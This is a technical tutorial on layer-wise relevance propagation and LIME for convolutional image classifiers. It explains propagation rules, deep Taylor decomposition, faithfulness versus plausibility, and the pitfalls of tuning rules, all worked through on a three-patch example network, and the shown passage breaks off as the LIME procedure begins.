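# Layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME for convolutional networks: computing explanations, testing their faithfulness and handling disagreement

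## What an explanation of one image prediction claims

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each of its classes, such as "rooster" or "car". An attribution method takes the same picture and one of those classes, and gives each pixel or region a number, called its attribution, for how much it counted for or against the class. A heatmap shows these attributions as colors. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME) are two well-known attribution methods. LRP passes the class score backward through the classifier to the pixels. LIME grays out parts of the picture and records how the score changes.

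People usually want a heatmap because they suspect that a classifier may be doing well on its test images for a bad reason. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning model that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, but a heatmap might if it reflects what the classifier uses.

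### The network and its score

A convolutional network is a stack of layers, each made of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. This cut-off is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its inputs from a small window of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, so the layer responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image. Pooling layers shrink the result by keeping the largest or the average value in each neighborhood. The last layers produce one score per class, called the logit, and a final function turns these scores into probabilities.

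The arithmetic in a convolutional network is simple, but there is too much of it for anyone to read the reason for a prediction from the calculations. Samek and colleagues report that VGG-16, a popular network with 16 layers, has 138 million weights and needs 15.5 billion operations to process one small image.

A much smaller network can show what the methods do. Its image has three patches, x1, x2 and x3, and each patch is either present (1) or gray (0). Two neurons feed one class score:

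h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 2x3)

h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3)

f = 2h1 + h2

There are no biases and no shared weights, and f plays the part of the logit. Eight on/off patterns are possible.

| Pattern x1x2x3 | h1 | h2 | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The image to explain is 111, with a score of 4. Removing patch 3 raises the score to 7, so patch 3 counts against the class in this image. In an otherwise gray image, though, adding patch 3 raises the score from 0 to 1. The patch raises h2 and lowers h1, but it lowers h1 only when something else has activated h1. A heatmap gives each patch a single number, so it cannot show both effects.

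### Contributions in a linear model, and why they do not carry over

The problem is easy to solve for a linear model. If the score is w1x1 + w2x2 + … + b, input i contributes w_i x_i. These contributions add up to the score, apart from the constant b. The sign of each contribution shows whether the input raises or lowers the score, and an absent input (x_i = 0) contributes nothing, however large its weight.

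An input's weight measures how much the output changes per unit of that input, which is different from how much the input contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments. The capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first sum plus 10 times the second. Someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first. However, an extra dollar would return $10 in the second investment and only $1.05 in the first.

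A deep network has no single weight for a pixel, and the nearest substitute is the gradient. For each input, it gives the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software computes the gradient by working backward from the score, multiplying by the weights on the way. A ReLU lets the signal through if its neuron is active and blocks it otherwise. At 111 both neurons are active, so the gradient is 2 × 2 = 4 for patch 1, 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 for patch 2, and 2 × (−2) + 1 = −3 for patch 3. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its patch gives an attribution called gradient times input, which is also 4, 3 and −3 here because every patch has the value 1.

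These add up to the score, 4. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, show that this holds for every ReLU network without biases. Around the image 111, the small network is the linear model 4x1 + 3x2 − 3x3, so the linear solution may seem to carry over.

The gradient does not hold for large changes. Suppose patch 1 fades gradually from 1 to 0. The score drops at a rate of 4 until x1 reaches 0.5, where the sum inside h1 reaches zero and the neuron switches off. Fading the patch further does not change the score. Removing the whole patch therefore lowers the score by 2 points, rather than the 4 that its gradient suggests.

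A real network has a vast number of these switches. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, argue that they make the gradient strongly local. It shows what would make a given car look more or less like a car, but little of what makes up the car as a whole. In very deep networks, the gradient also becomes erratic and the heatmap noisy. Some functions have no natural way to divide the score among their inputs. If the score is x times y, for example, neither input contributes anything when the other is zero, so any split of the credit is a convention.

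### Three questions that a heatmap may answer

People read a heatmap in at least three ways: as showing how the score responds to a small change, how the score divides among the pixels, or what happens to the score when a region is removed. In a linear model where gray is encoded as zero, the weights and inputs determine all three answers. But the answers already differ for the image 111.

| Question | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Sum |
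|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a small change (squared gradient) | 16 | 9 | 9 | 34 |
| Division of the score (gradient times input) | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Loss of score on removing one patch | 2 | 3 | −3 | 2 |

**Reaction.** Heatmaps of this kind are usually called sensitivity analysis, and they often show the square of the gradient. Squaring gives patches 2 and 3 the same value, although one supports the class and the other opposes it. Montavon and colleagues write that sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", when the user probably wanted to know what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a rooster standing partly behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity heatmap marks the flowers because changing those pixels to uncover more of the bird would raise the rooster score, even though the flowers themselves are not evidence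 of a rooster.

The three-patch network behaves the same way on the image 110. Patch 3 is gray there, but its gradient is still −3 because adding the patch would lower the score. Gradient times input gives patch 3 a value of 0. The gradient is correct and is useful, for example, for finding tiny changes that fool a classifier, but it describes images other than this one.

**Division.** In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out to write the score as a sum of one term per pixel, positive for evidence in favor of the class and negative for evidence against it. LRP starts with the score at the output and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs according to how much each contributed to the neuron's sum, though the exact formula, or propagation rule, can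 differ between layers. These shares are called relevance, and in the basic scheme their total is the same at every layer. LRP needs access to the network's weights and the activity of every neuron, and takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

Bach and colleagues show that a score can be split into parts that add up correctly but are still unreasonable. For example, if three patches contribute 4, 3 and −3, the score is 4. Dividing it in proportion to the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, gives the patches 1.6, 1.2 and 1.2. These shares still sum to 4, but patch 3 now appears to support the class when it actually lowered the score. The 2015 paper defines LRP by constraints that many different procedures can meet, so the choice of procedure matters.

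**Removal.** This method takes a region away and runs the network again. The score falls from 4 to 2 without patch 1, falls to 1 without patch 2, and rises to 7 without patch 3. Patch 2 now ranks as the most important because removing it lowers the score most, whereas patch 1 ranked above it in the division because it had the larger share. Both rankings are correct, since a patch's share and the effect of removing it are different quantities.

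The losses add up to 2, but removing all three patches at once produces a loss of 4. The single removals fix the three numbers at 2, 3 and −3, so no set of three numbers can also match the loss from removing all the patches together. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the five attribution methods they compare, including gradient times input and one-at-a-time removal, predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only when the model behaves linearly. All five then give the same answer.

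LIME is also a removal method, but it removes regions in many combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels, and gray out random selections of them. The classifier scores each altered picture, and LIME fits a small linear model to the scores. The model's weights, one per superpixel, are the explanation. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any image classifier, even one whose internals are secret. It is slow by comparison. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. The two methods may also explain different numbers, because Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability of the class, while LRP normally starts from the logit.

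The choice of regions limits what LIME can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole image, so a list of present and absent superpixels cannot express it.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 methods that simulate removing features. They describe each method by how it removes features, which output it measures, and how it summarizes the results as attributions. A network needs a value at every pixel, so removing a pixel always means replacing its value. In the three-patch network gray is zero by definition, but in a photograph a gray square is another visible object. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that solid-color blocks on a tissue slide don't look like any tissue and distort the attributions.

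### Where LRP and LIME are still in use

The default explanation method in medical imaging is Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, rather than LRP or LIME. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, name both LRP and LIME as representative attribution methods, but Grad-CAM and its variants were the most common in the 32 studies of three-dimensional scans that they mapped. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, list LIME in 2 of 61 studies. LIME is more common in brain-tumor work, where *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* names it among the three most common methods, although only 40 of the 213 studies used any explanation method. LIME is still useful in hospitals because it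 doesn't need access to a model's internals, which commercial pathology software often doesn't provide.

Outside medicine, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies LIME to classifiers of document images and examines how the division into superpixels affects the result. LRP has been used on data less like photographs. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a convolutional network that takes DNA sequences as input. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) uses it to trace predictions of cell type back to individual genes. The distinction between division and reaction appears again in climate and weather research, where *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends LRP for checking which variables a network relies on but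 considers it less suited to finding where the physical system itself is unstable.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can look right and still misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. A faithful heatmap of the horse classifier would highlight the copyright tag, and anyone expecting it to highlight the horse would think the heatmap was wrong. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model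 arrived at it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They construct a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn which predictions to trust, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its prediction.

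An image heatmap can also look convincing without showing what the classifier uses. An edge detector, which involves no classifier, also draws a neat outline of the animal in a photograph. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cautions that a heatmap of a breast scan may highlight the lesion even though altering that region barely changes the prediction. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a network for recognizing crop diseases from leaves, reports that deleting the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM and a close variant lowered the prediction more slowly than deleting pixels at random. The paper attributes this to evidence spread over the whole leaf, so that plenty remains after one compact region is deleted. That may well be right, but it would mean that a compact bright spot is a poor description of what the network uses.

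Much published work still checks only whether explanations are plausible. Of the 61 dental studies that Al-Hammad and colleagues tabulate, 27 evaluated their explanations only qualitatively and another 12 relied on expert opinion. An expert can say whether a highlighted tooth is decayed, but finding out whether the network used that tooth requires an experiment on the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg caution that every explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails and call it "not faithful". They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. For the image 111, that means comparing each set of attributions with the table of eight scores, which already lists the score after every removal.

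## How to compute an LRP heatmap and choose its rules

Computing an LRP heatmap requires one forward pass through the network, one backward pass, and a propagation rule for each layer. Only the choice of rules requires judgment. In the three-patch network, this choice determines whether patch 3 appears to oppose the class or support it.

### The backward pass

1. Run the image through the network and store every neuron's output, known as its activation.
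2. Pick a class and set the relevance of its output neuron to its logit. The other classes start at zero.
3. Going down layer by layer, divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs. A neuron that feeds several neurons above it adds up the shares it receives from them.
4. At the pixels, add the relevance of the red, green and blue values, so that each pixel has one number.
5. Draw the numbers as colors, usually red for positive and blue for negative.

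Step 2 can use a class other than the predicted one. Samek and colleagues suggest that starting from the correct class may help when the network gets an image wrong. Convolutional layers need no separate formula. Because their neurons' windows overlap, one input value can receive shares of relevance from many neurons.

Drawing the heatmap can hide information. For their image heatmaps, Samek and colleagues take the absolute value of the relevance and blur the result slightly, so patches with relevance 3 and −3 get the same color. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, cut off the highest and lowest 1% of values so that a few outliers do not wash out the rest. Both choices change what a reader sees without changing the relevance itself, so they belong in the caption.

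### What conservation leaves open

The condition that gives LRP its character is conservation. If R stands for relevance, then

f(x) = sum of R over the top layer = … = sum of R over the pixels.

Bach and colleagues get this from two local requirements. A neuron's relevance must equal the sum of the shares it receives, and also the sum of the shares it passes down. Many procedures meet both requirements.

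The paper also considers two other properties. First, among inputs that increase a neuron's total, one that contributes more should not receive less relevance. Second, an input that opposes the total should receive relevance of the opposite sign. The paper's simplest formula has this sign property, but the definition does not require it. A rule can therefore conserve relevance exactly and still show opposing evidence as supporting evidence.

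### The main rules

In the formulas below, a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_jk is the weight from j to a neuron k in the layer above, and R_k is the relevance of k to be divided among its inputs. Sums over i include all inputs of k. A superscript plus replaces negative numbers with zero, and a superscript minus replaces positive numbers with zero.

The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution:

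R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik ] R_k

For the image 111, the hidden neurons h1 and h2 each contribute 2 to the score of 4, so each receives a relevance of 2. The activation of h1 is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so it gives patches 1, 2 and 3 relevances of 4, 2 and −4. The activation of h2 is 1 + 1 = 2, so it gives patches 2 and 3 a relevance of 1 each. The total relevances of the three patches are 4, 3 and −3.

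The shares from h1 are large because its inputs nearly cancel. If the weight of patch 3 were −2.9 instead of −2, h1 would have an activation of 0.1 and a relevance of only 0.2, yet it would pass on 4, 2 and −5.8. A neuron that hardly affects the score would dominate the heatmap. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) see division by small sums as the main weakness of LRP-0 in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. In a ReLU network, this effect is limited because a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel also has little relevance to divide. It is no longer limited if the software leaves the bias out of the sum, as their version of the formula does, because the neuron can then have a sizable output while the denominator is close to zero.

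LRP-ε adds a small constant to that number:

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / (ε + Σ_i a_i w_ik) ] R_k

If the sum can be negative, ε takes the sum's sign. The constant absorbs relevance, mostly from neurons whose inputs cancel. In the example with the weight of −2.9, an ε of 0.1 in the lower layer would halve the shares from h1 but reduce those from h2 by only about 5%. Negative contributions stay negative, but the relevances add up to less than the score.

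LRP-γ favors positive weights. Samek and colleagues credit it to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*:

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w_ik⁺) ] R_k

The γ rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones unchanged. With γ = 1, the contributions to h1 become 4, 2 and −2, so the patches receive 2, 1 and −1 of its relevance of 2. Adding the shares from h2 gives totals of 2, 2 and 0. For any γ, patch 3 receives a total of 1 − 4/(1 + 3γ), which is negative when γ is below 1 and positive when γ is above 1. The sign of its relevance therefore depends only on the choice of γ. At γ = 0.25, which Nyiri and Gibaru use as a common value, patch 3 receives about −1.29.

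LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately:

R_j = Σ_k [ α (a_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (a_i w_ik)⁺ − β (a_j w_jk)⁻ / Σ_i (a_i w_ik)⁻ ] R_k, with α − β = 1

The setting α = 1, β = 0, written LRP-α1β0, ignores negative contributions. It divides the relevance of h1 between patches 1 and 2 in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives patch totals of 4/3, 5/3 and 1. As γ grows, LRP-γ approaches the same result.

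Another common setting is α = 2, β = 1, which keeps some of the negative evidence. However, the neuron h2 has no negative inputs, so the formula doubles its positive shares and subtracts nothing, and h2 passes on 4 units instead of 2. Software must use α = 1 for such neurons to conserve relevance.

| Rule, for the image 111 | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
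| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 1.60 | 1.33 | −1.07 | 1.87 |
| LRP-α2β1, with the exception | 2.67 | 2.33 | −1 | 4 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1 | 4 |

Checking that the relevance adds up to the score would not reveal the problem with patch 3, but the table of eight scores does, since removing the patch raises the score from 4 to 7. The positive value from LRP-α1β0 is therefore wrong as a statement about removal. It correctly reflects that patch 3 supplies half the activation of h2, but the rule discards the patch's effect on h1. However, LRP-α1β0 ranks patch 2 above patch 1, which agrees with the single removals, while LRP-0 ranks them the other way round, so neither rule is better in every respect.

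### The pixel layer

LRP-γ and LRP-αβ assume that a layer's inputs are never negative. That holds after a ReLU, but preprocessing often shifts pixel values so that some are below zero. The zB-rule for the first layer uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l and h:

R_i = Σ_k [ (x_i w_ik − l_i w_ik⁺ − h_i w_ik⁻) / Σ_m (x_m w_mk − l_m w_mk⁺ − h_m w_mk⁻) ] R_k

The zB-rule credits each pixel for how far it is from the least favorable value it could have had. No contribution can be negative, and an empty region can receive relevance. Take the image 110, which scores 7, with limits of 0 and 1. Neuron h1 has a relevance of 6, and patch 3 gets 2.4 of it for being gray, because its presence would have lowered h1. Patches 1, 2 and 3 end up with 2.4, 2.2 and 2.4, whereas LRP-0 gives patch 3 nothing. This is defensible, since the absence of patch 3 does keep the score up, but someone who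 reads the heatmap as a list of things in the picture will misunderstand it.

The w²-rule is an alternative for inputs without fixed limits. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. The flat rule spreads relevance evenly over a neuron's inputs. Samek and colleagues recommend it only for showing which region a neuron covers or for lowering the resolution of a heatmap.

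### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The LRP-0 result of 4, 3 and −3 is the same as gradient times input, and this is no accident. In a ReLU network without biases, the sum below the fraction line in LRP-0 is the activation of neuron k, provided that k is active. Write c_k for R_k / a_k, the relevance per unit of activation. The rule then becomes

R_j = a_j Σ_k w_jk c_k, so c_j = Σ_k w_jk c_k,

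where the sum covers the active neurons. That is the backward calculation of the gradient. At the output, c is 1, because the relevance is the score itself. So c is the gradient at every layer, and R_j is the gradient multiplied by the activation. In the example, c is 2 for h1 and 1 for h2, the same as their weights in the score.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace this observation to 2016 work by Shrikumar and colleagues. The observation means that LRP-0 applied throughout a deep network adds nothing to the gradient and is just as noisy, so any benefit of LRP over the gradient has to come from the other rules.

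The same algebra makes the other rules easy to program. For LRP-γ, the software computes the sums with the enlarged weights, divides the relevance by those sums, passes the result back through the layer with its ordinary gradient code, and multiplies by the activations. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) also describes LRP as the chain rule of calculus with different factors.

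### Biases, pooling, normalization and skip connections

Real networks contain parts that the three-patch network lacks, such as biases. A bias acts like an extra input that always has the value 1, and it can receive a share of the relevance. If h2 had a bias of 1, its activation at 111 would be 3 and the score would be 5. If the bias keeps its share, LRP-0 still gives the patches 4, 3 and −3, and one unit of relevance never reaches the image. If the software leaves the bias out of the division, the patches get 4, 3.5 and −2.5, which add up to 5. The second version conserves relevance by giving patches 2 and 3 the bias's share, which would be there without them. Binder and colleagues set the biases to zero in the backward pass for LRP-αβ, so both conventions are in use.

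For max-pooling, the usual rule gives all the relevance to the input with the largest value. Nyiri and Gibaru's version passes relevance to every position that has the maximum value. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply.

Batch normalization rescales a layer's values to make training easier. After training, it multiplies by a fixed number s and adds a fixed number t. The standard treatment merges it into the neighboring layer before LRP starts. If the layer before it computes w·a + b, the merged layer has weights sw and bias sb + t. The predictions stay the same, but the heatmap may not. Suppose the normalization multiplies a positive sum by −1 and adds 5. If it were kept as a separate layer under LRP-α1β0, all the relevance would go to the constant 5 and none to the image. After merging, the negative weights become positive, so their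 inputs receive a share. *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) keeps the normalization separate, so two programs can produce different heatmaps even when they use the same rule.

Residual networks such as ResNet contain skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. LRP divides the relevance at the addition, propagates it back through both branches, and adds the results where the branches began. If the skip connection supplies 4 and the block −3, the sum is 1, and LRP-0 multiplies the relevance by 4 for the skip connection and by −3 for the block. LRP-α1β0 assigns all the relevance to the skip connection. Nyiri and Gibaru found visible artifacts when the relevance from the two branches was on different scales, so they rescale each branch's relevance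 to restore its total before adding.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) presents the best-known attempt to justify choosing one LRP rule over another. Deep Taylor decomposition is based on the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by a linear function. Each input's contribution is its distance from the reference point times the slope for that input. This works badly for a whole network because the slope changes too often between the image and any useful reference point, so deep Taylor decomposition makes a separate small expansion at every neuron.

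It starts by assuming that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant c. As long as the neuron is active, its relevance is then a linear function of its inputs, and an expansion is exact. The reference point is a set of inputs at which the neuron's activation has just reached zero. Input j receives

(a_j − reference value of j) × w_jk × c.

Different reference points give different rules. For h1 at the image 111, c is 2 and the weights are 2, 1 and −2:

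| Rule | Reference values for patches 1, 2, 3 | Distance from the image | Shares of h1's relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 2, −4 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 2, 1, −1 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 4/3, 2/3, 0 |
| w²-rule | 7/9, 8/9, 11/9 | 2/9, 1/9, −2/9 | 8/9, 2/9, 8/9 |

The table explains the result for patch 3. LRP-0 compares the image with an entirely gray one. LRP-α1β0 compares it with an image in which patches 1 and 2 have faded by a third and patch 3 is unchanged, so patch 3 receives no relevance. The w²-rule uses the nearest reference point, but at that point patch 3 would have to be brighter than any patch can be. The zB-rule avoids this by keeping the reference point within the allowed range.

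Samek and colleagues regard this framework as a strength of LRP because the rules no longer look arbitrary. They argue that a closer reference point puts the prediction in a better context, while the distant origin used by LRP-0 brings in irrelevant factors. The framework covers LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-γ and LRP-α1β0, but not the other settings of LRP-αβ.

### The objection to the derivation

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the derivation does not support the rules. An expansion is valid only if the reference point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge this region, so it does not remove the restriction that made a single expansion impractical. The usual rules also do not ensure that the reference points stay inside the region. They tested this on an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and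 1,000 random inputs. With LRP-γ at γ = 1, only 38.7% of the reference points had the same gradient as the input, although the derivation requires all of them to. About 14% produced exactly the same network output as the input, so they could not explain that output. One small random network is weak evidence about trained ones, but Sixt and Landgraf needed only a counterexample.

Their other argument is more damaging. If the reference points stay fixed when a layer's inputs change slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance from the reference point, which is close to the method it was supposed to improve on. If the reference points move with the inputs, their movement enters the calculation at the next layer down, and a suitable choice of movement can produce any explanation. Shapley values, another way of dividing a total among contributors, follow uniquely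 from four stated principles, but deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

The three-patch network is so shallow that the first objection does not apply to it. The relevance of h1 is a constant times its activation, and every reference point in the table is at the edge of the right region. The derivation therefore works for this network, but it still justifies relevances of −3, 0 and 1 for the same patch.

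Samek and colleagues' chapter, which predates the critique, offers a partial defense. They present the constant c as an approximation and argue that, under LRP-γ, it depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any single activation. This may be a fair reason to expect c to change slowly, but it doesn't narrow the choice of reference point, which is the objection that still holds in the small network.

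One can also defend the rules without the derivation, by testing whether their heatmaps are faithful. Binder, who also co-wrote the original LRP paper, seems to lean toward this defense. The 2025 paper says that LRP explanations have consistently scored well on faithfulness, but that the reasons "remain insufficiently understood". This position is reasonable. On this view, deep Taylor decomposition helps us understand what a rule does, but it is not evidence that a particular heatmap is right.

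### Choosing a composite

In practice, most people use different rules for different layers. Sixt and Landgraf report that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended in 2020 a composite of LRP-0 in the fully connected layers at the top and LRP-α1β0 in the convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues use LRP-ε at the top instead in their example, a photograph of a rooster. The 2019 overview by Montavon, Binder and colleagues combines LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ. The first layer usually gets a rule designed for pixel inputs.

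Few layers remain near the output, so the function there is fairly simple and a rule that follows it closely does little harm. The top layers also contain neurons that count against the class, and a signed rule keeps that information. In the lower layers, the many layers above make it hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt, so the composite favors positive contributions, which gives a smoother but less exact heatmap. The main reason to avoid positive-only rules in the top layers is that using them in every layer can make the heatmap nearly the same for every class.

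A composite only partly solves that problem. Sixt and Landgraf point out that LRP-α1β0 still produces a fixed pattern in the convolutional part, which the upper layers can only brighten or darken region by region. If the last convolutional layer is 8 by 8, the upper layers adjust the pattern on an 8-by-8 grid. A composite also doesn't fix the result for patch 3 in the three-patch network. Using LRP-0 in the top layer and LRP-α1β0 below again gives 4/3, 5/3 and 1.

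The advice also varies with the network. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest trying LRP-α1β0 in every hidden layer, partly because it has no setting to adjust, but they say in the same chapter that it tends to be too unselective on a typical image classifier. It did better than a composite on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf quote the 2019 overview as telling users to inspect the layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". That is a sensible way to choose a display, but using it to choose between rules that disagree about patch 3 selects for plausibility instead of faithfulness.

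A good default is a composite that uses LRP-ε in the upper layers and LRP-γ, with a small γ, in the lower layers. It keeps some negative evidence. A second run with LRP-0 in all layers takes little extra computation. If the two runs give a region opposite signs, the sign depends on the rule and should not be reported as a finding about the network.

### Rules that drop or change conservation

Some recent variants give up strict conservation. Nyiri and Gibaru's relative LRP multiplies relevance by weight and activation at each step, then divides by the number of inputs instead of the sum of the weighted activations. It needs no settings, and it avoids small denominators except when rescaling skip connections. Nyiri and Gibaru say it conserves relevance up to a factor that is the same for all inputs. In the three-patch network, though, h1 and h2 both receive 4 units, but h1 passes on 4/3 and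 h2 passes on 8/3. The factor differs between neurons, so the method favors neurons whose inputs agree. The patches end up with 8/3, 8/3 and −4/3.

To test it, they kept only the most relevant pixels of handwritten digits and checked whether a network could still classify them. Accuracy quickly passed 95% with every method, so the test hardly distinguished the methods. The paper then argues that relevance should be concentrated on the digit, which is a judgment about how the heatmap looks.

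Vukadin and colleagues object that LRP-α1β0 treats two hidden neurons alike if both output 1, even when one computes 2 − 1 and the other 6 − 5. They think the second deserves more credit because its contributions are larger. Their rule, absLRP, keeps the positive contributions and divides them by the absolute value of the neuron's output, so the second neuron passes on three times as much as the first. Starting from the logit, absLRP gives the three patches 4, 3 and 1, a total of 8. Both neurons affect the score equally, so the extra credit is a convention rather than a correction. The rule also has the same blind spot for patch 3 as LRP-α1β0.

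### Bounds on LRP values

Binder and colleagues derive bounds on how large LRP values can become. Their practical concern is averaging heatmaps over many slightly altered copies of an image, because the number of copies needed depends on how widely the values can vary. The bound for the gradient multiplies together the sizes of the weights in every layer, but the bound for LRP-αβ does not depend on the weights. With β = 0 and a starting relevance of 1, every LRP value lies between 0 and 1.

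The guarantee weakens quickly for other settings. With β = 1 and 16 layers, the bound on the total positive relevance is 2³¹, or about two billion. This bound is independent of the weights but too large to rule out much. For LRP-γ, the bound holds only if γ is large enough to limit the negative contributions to each neuron. The experiments use γ = 100 and γ = 1,000. At γ = 100, patch 3 gets 0.99, so the rule is practically the same as LRP-α1β0.

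Measurements support this. On the first 1,000 images of a standard test set, averages of gradients varied hundreds or thousands of times more than averages of LRP maps, mostly because of a difference in scale. On ResNet-50, with 25 noisy copies per average, the ratio was 447 for LRP-α1β0 but fell to 2.2 when the maps were rescaled to the same overall size. With β = 1, the rescaled ratio was 1.0. LRP-α1β0 therefore gives modestly more stable averages. But the paper also uses its insensitivity to the size of the weights to explain why LRP maps change little when a network's weights are randomized.

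### Tuning the rules on a faithfulness score

If theory cannot settle the choice, a computer can search for the best settings. EVO-LRP does this for VGG-16. It applies one type of rule to the whole network but lets α or ε differ from layer to layer. An evolutionary algorithm proposes 100 candidates at a time and uses their scores to guide the next round, for up to 300 rounds. Zhang and colleagues score the candidates on 64 images for faithfulness, for how concentrated the heatmap is, or for how little it changes when the image changes slightly. To measure faithfulness, they mask some pixels and correlate the network's output with the relevance of those pixels.

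The tuned LRP-αβ scored 1.46 on faithfulness, against 0.09 for LRP-0 and 2.24 for LIME. The paper defines faithfulness as a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, so these numbers measure something else. The comparison omits LRP-αβ with ordinary settings, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from tuning and how much from switching rules. Tuned LRP-ε did slightly worse than LRP-0, which is odd, because the search could have come close to LRP-0 by choosing a tiny ε.

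Tuning a rule for the highest correlation can select a misleading explanation, and better arithmetic would not prevent this. In the three-patch network, suppose someone tunes γ to maximize the correlation between the relevance and the single-removal losses of 2, 3 and −3. LRP-0 reaches 0.96. The best setting, γ = 3, gives relevance of 1.6, 1.8 and 0.6 and a correlation of exactly 1. Yet it presents patch 3 as evidence for the class, when removing that patch raises the class score. Correlation ignores a constant added to every value, so it can be perfect even when a patch's relevance has the wrong sign.

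A high faithfulness score is some evidence that a heatmap reflects the network, but if the LRP rules were tuned on that score, it mostly shows that the search succeeded in raising it. Testing on new images can reveal whether the settings suit only the 64 images used in the search, but it can't reveal a flaw in the score itself, because the score will reward the same mistake on every image. Anyone who tunes LRP rules therefore needs a second test that was not used in the search and that fails in a different way. For γ = 3, comparing the sign of each patch's relevance with the effect of removing that patch would be enough.

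## How to compute a LIME explanation and choose its settings

LIME has more settings than LRP, and most of them can change the explanation. In the three-patch network, patch 1 can rank above, below or level with patch 2 under different reasonable settings.

### From image to coefficients

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
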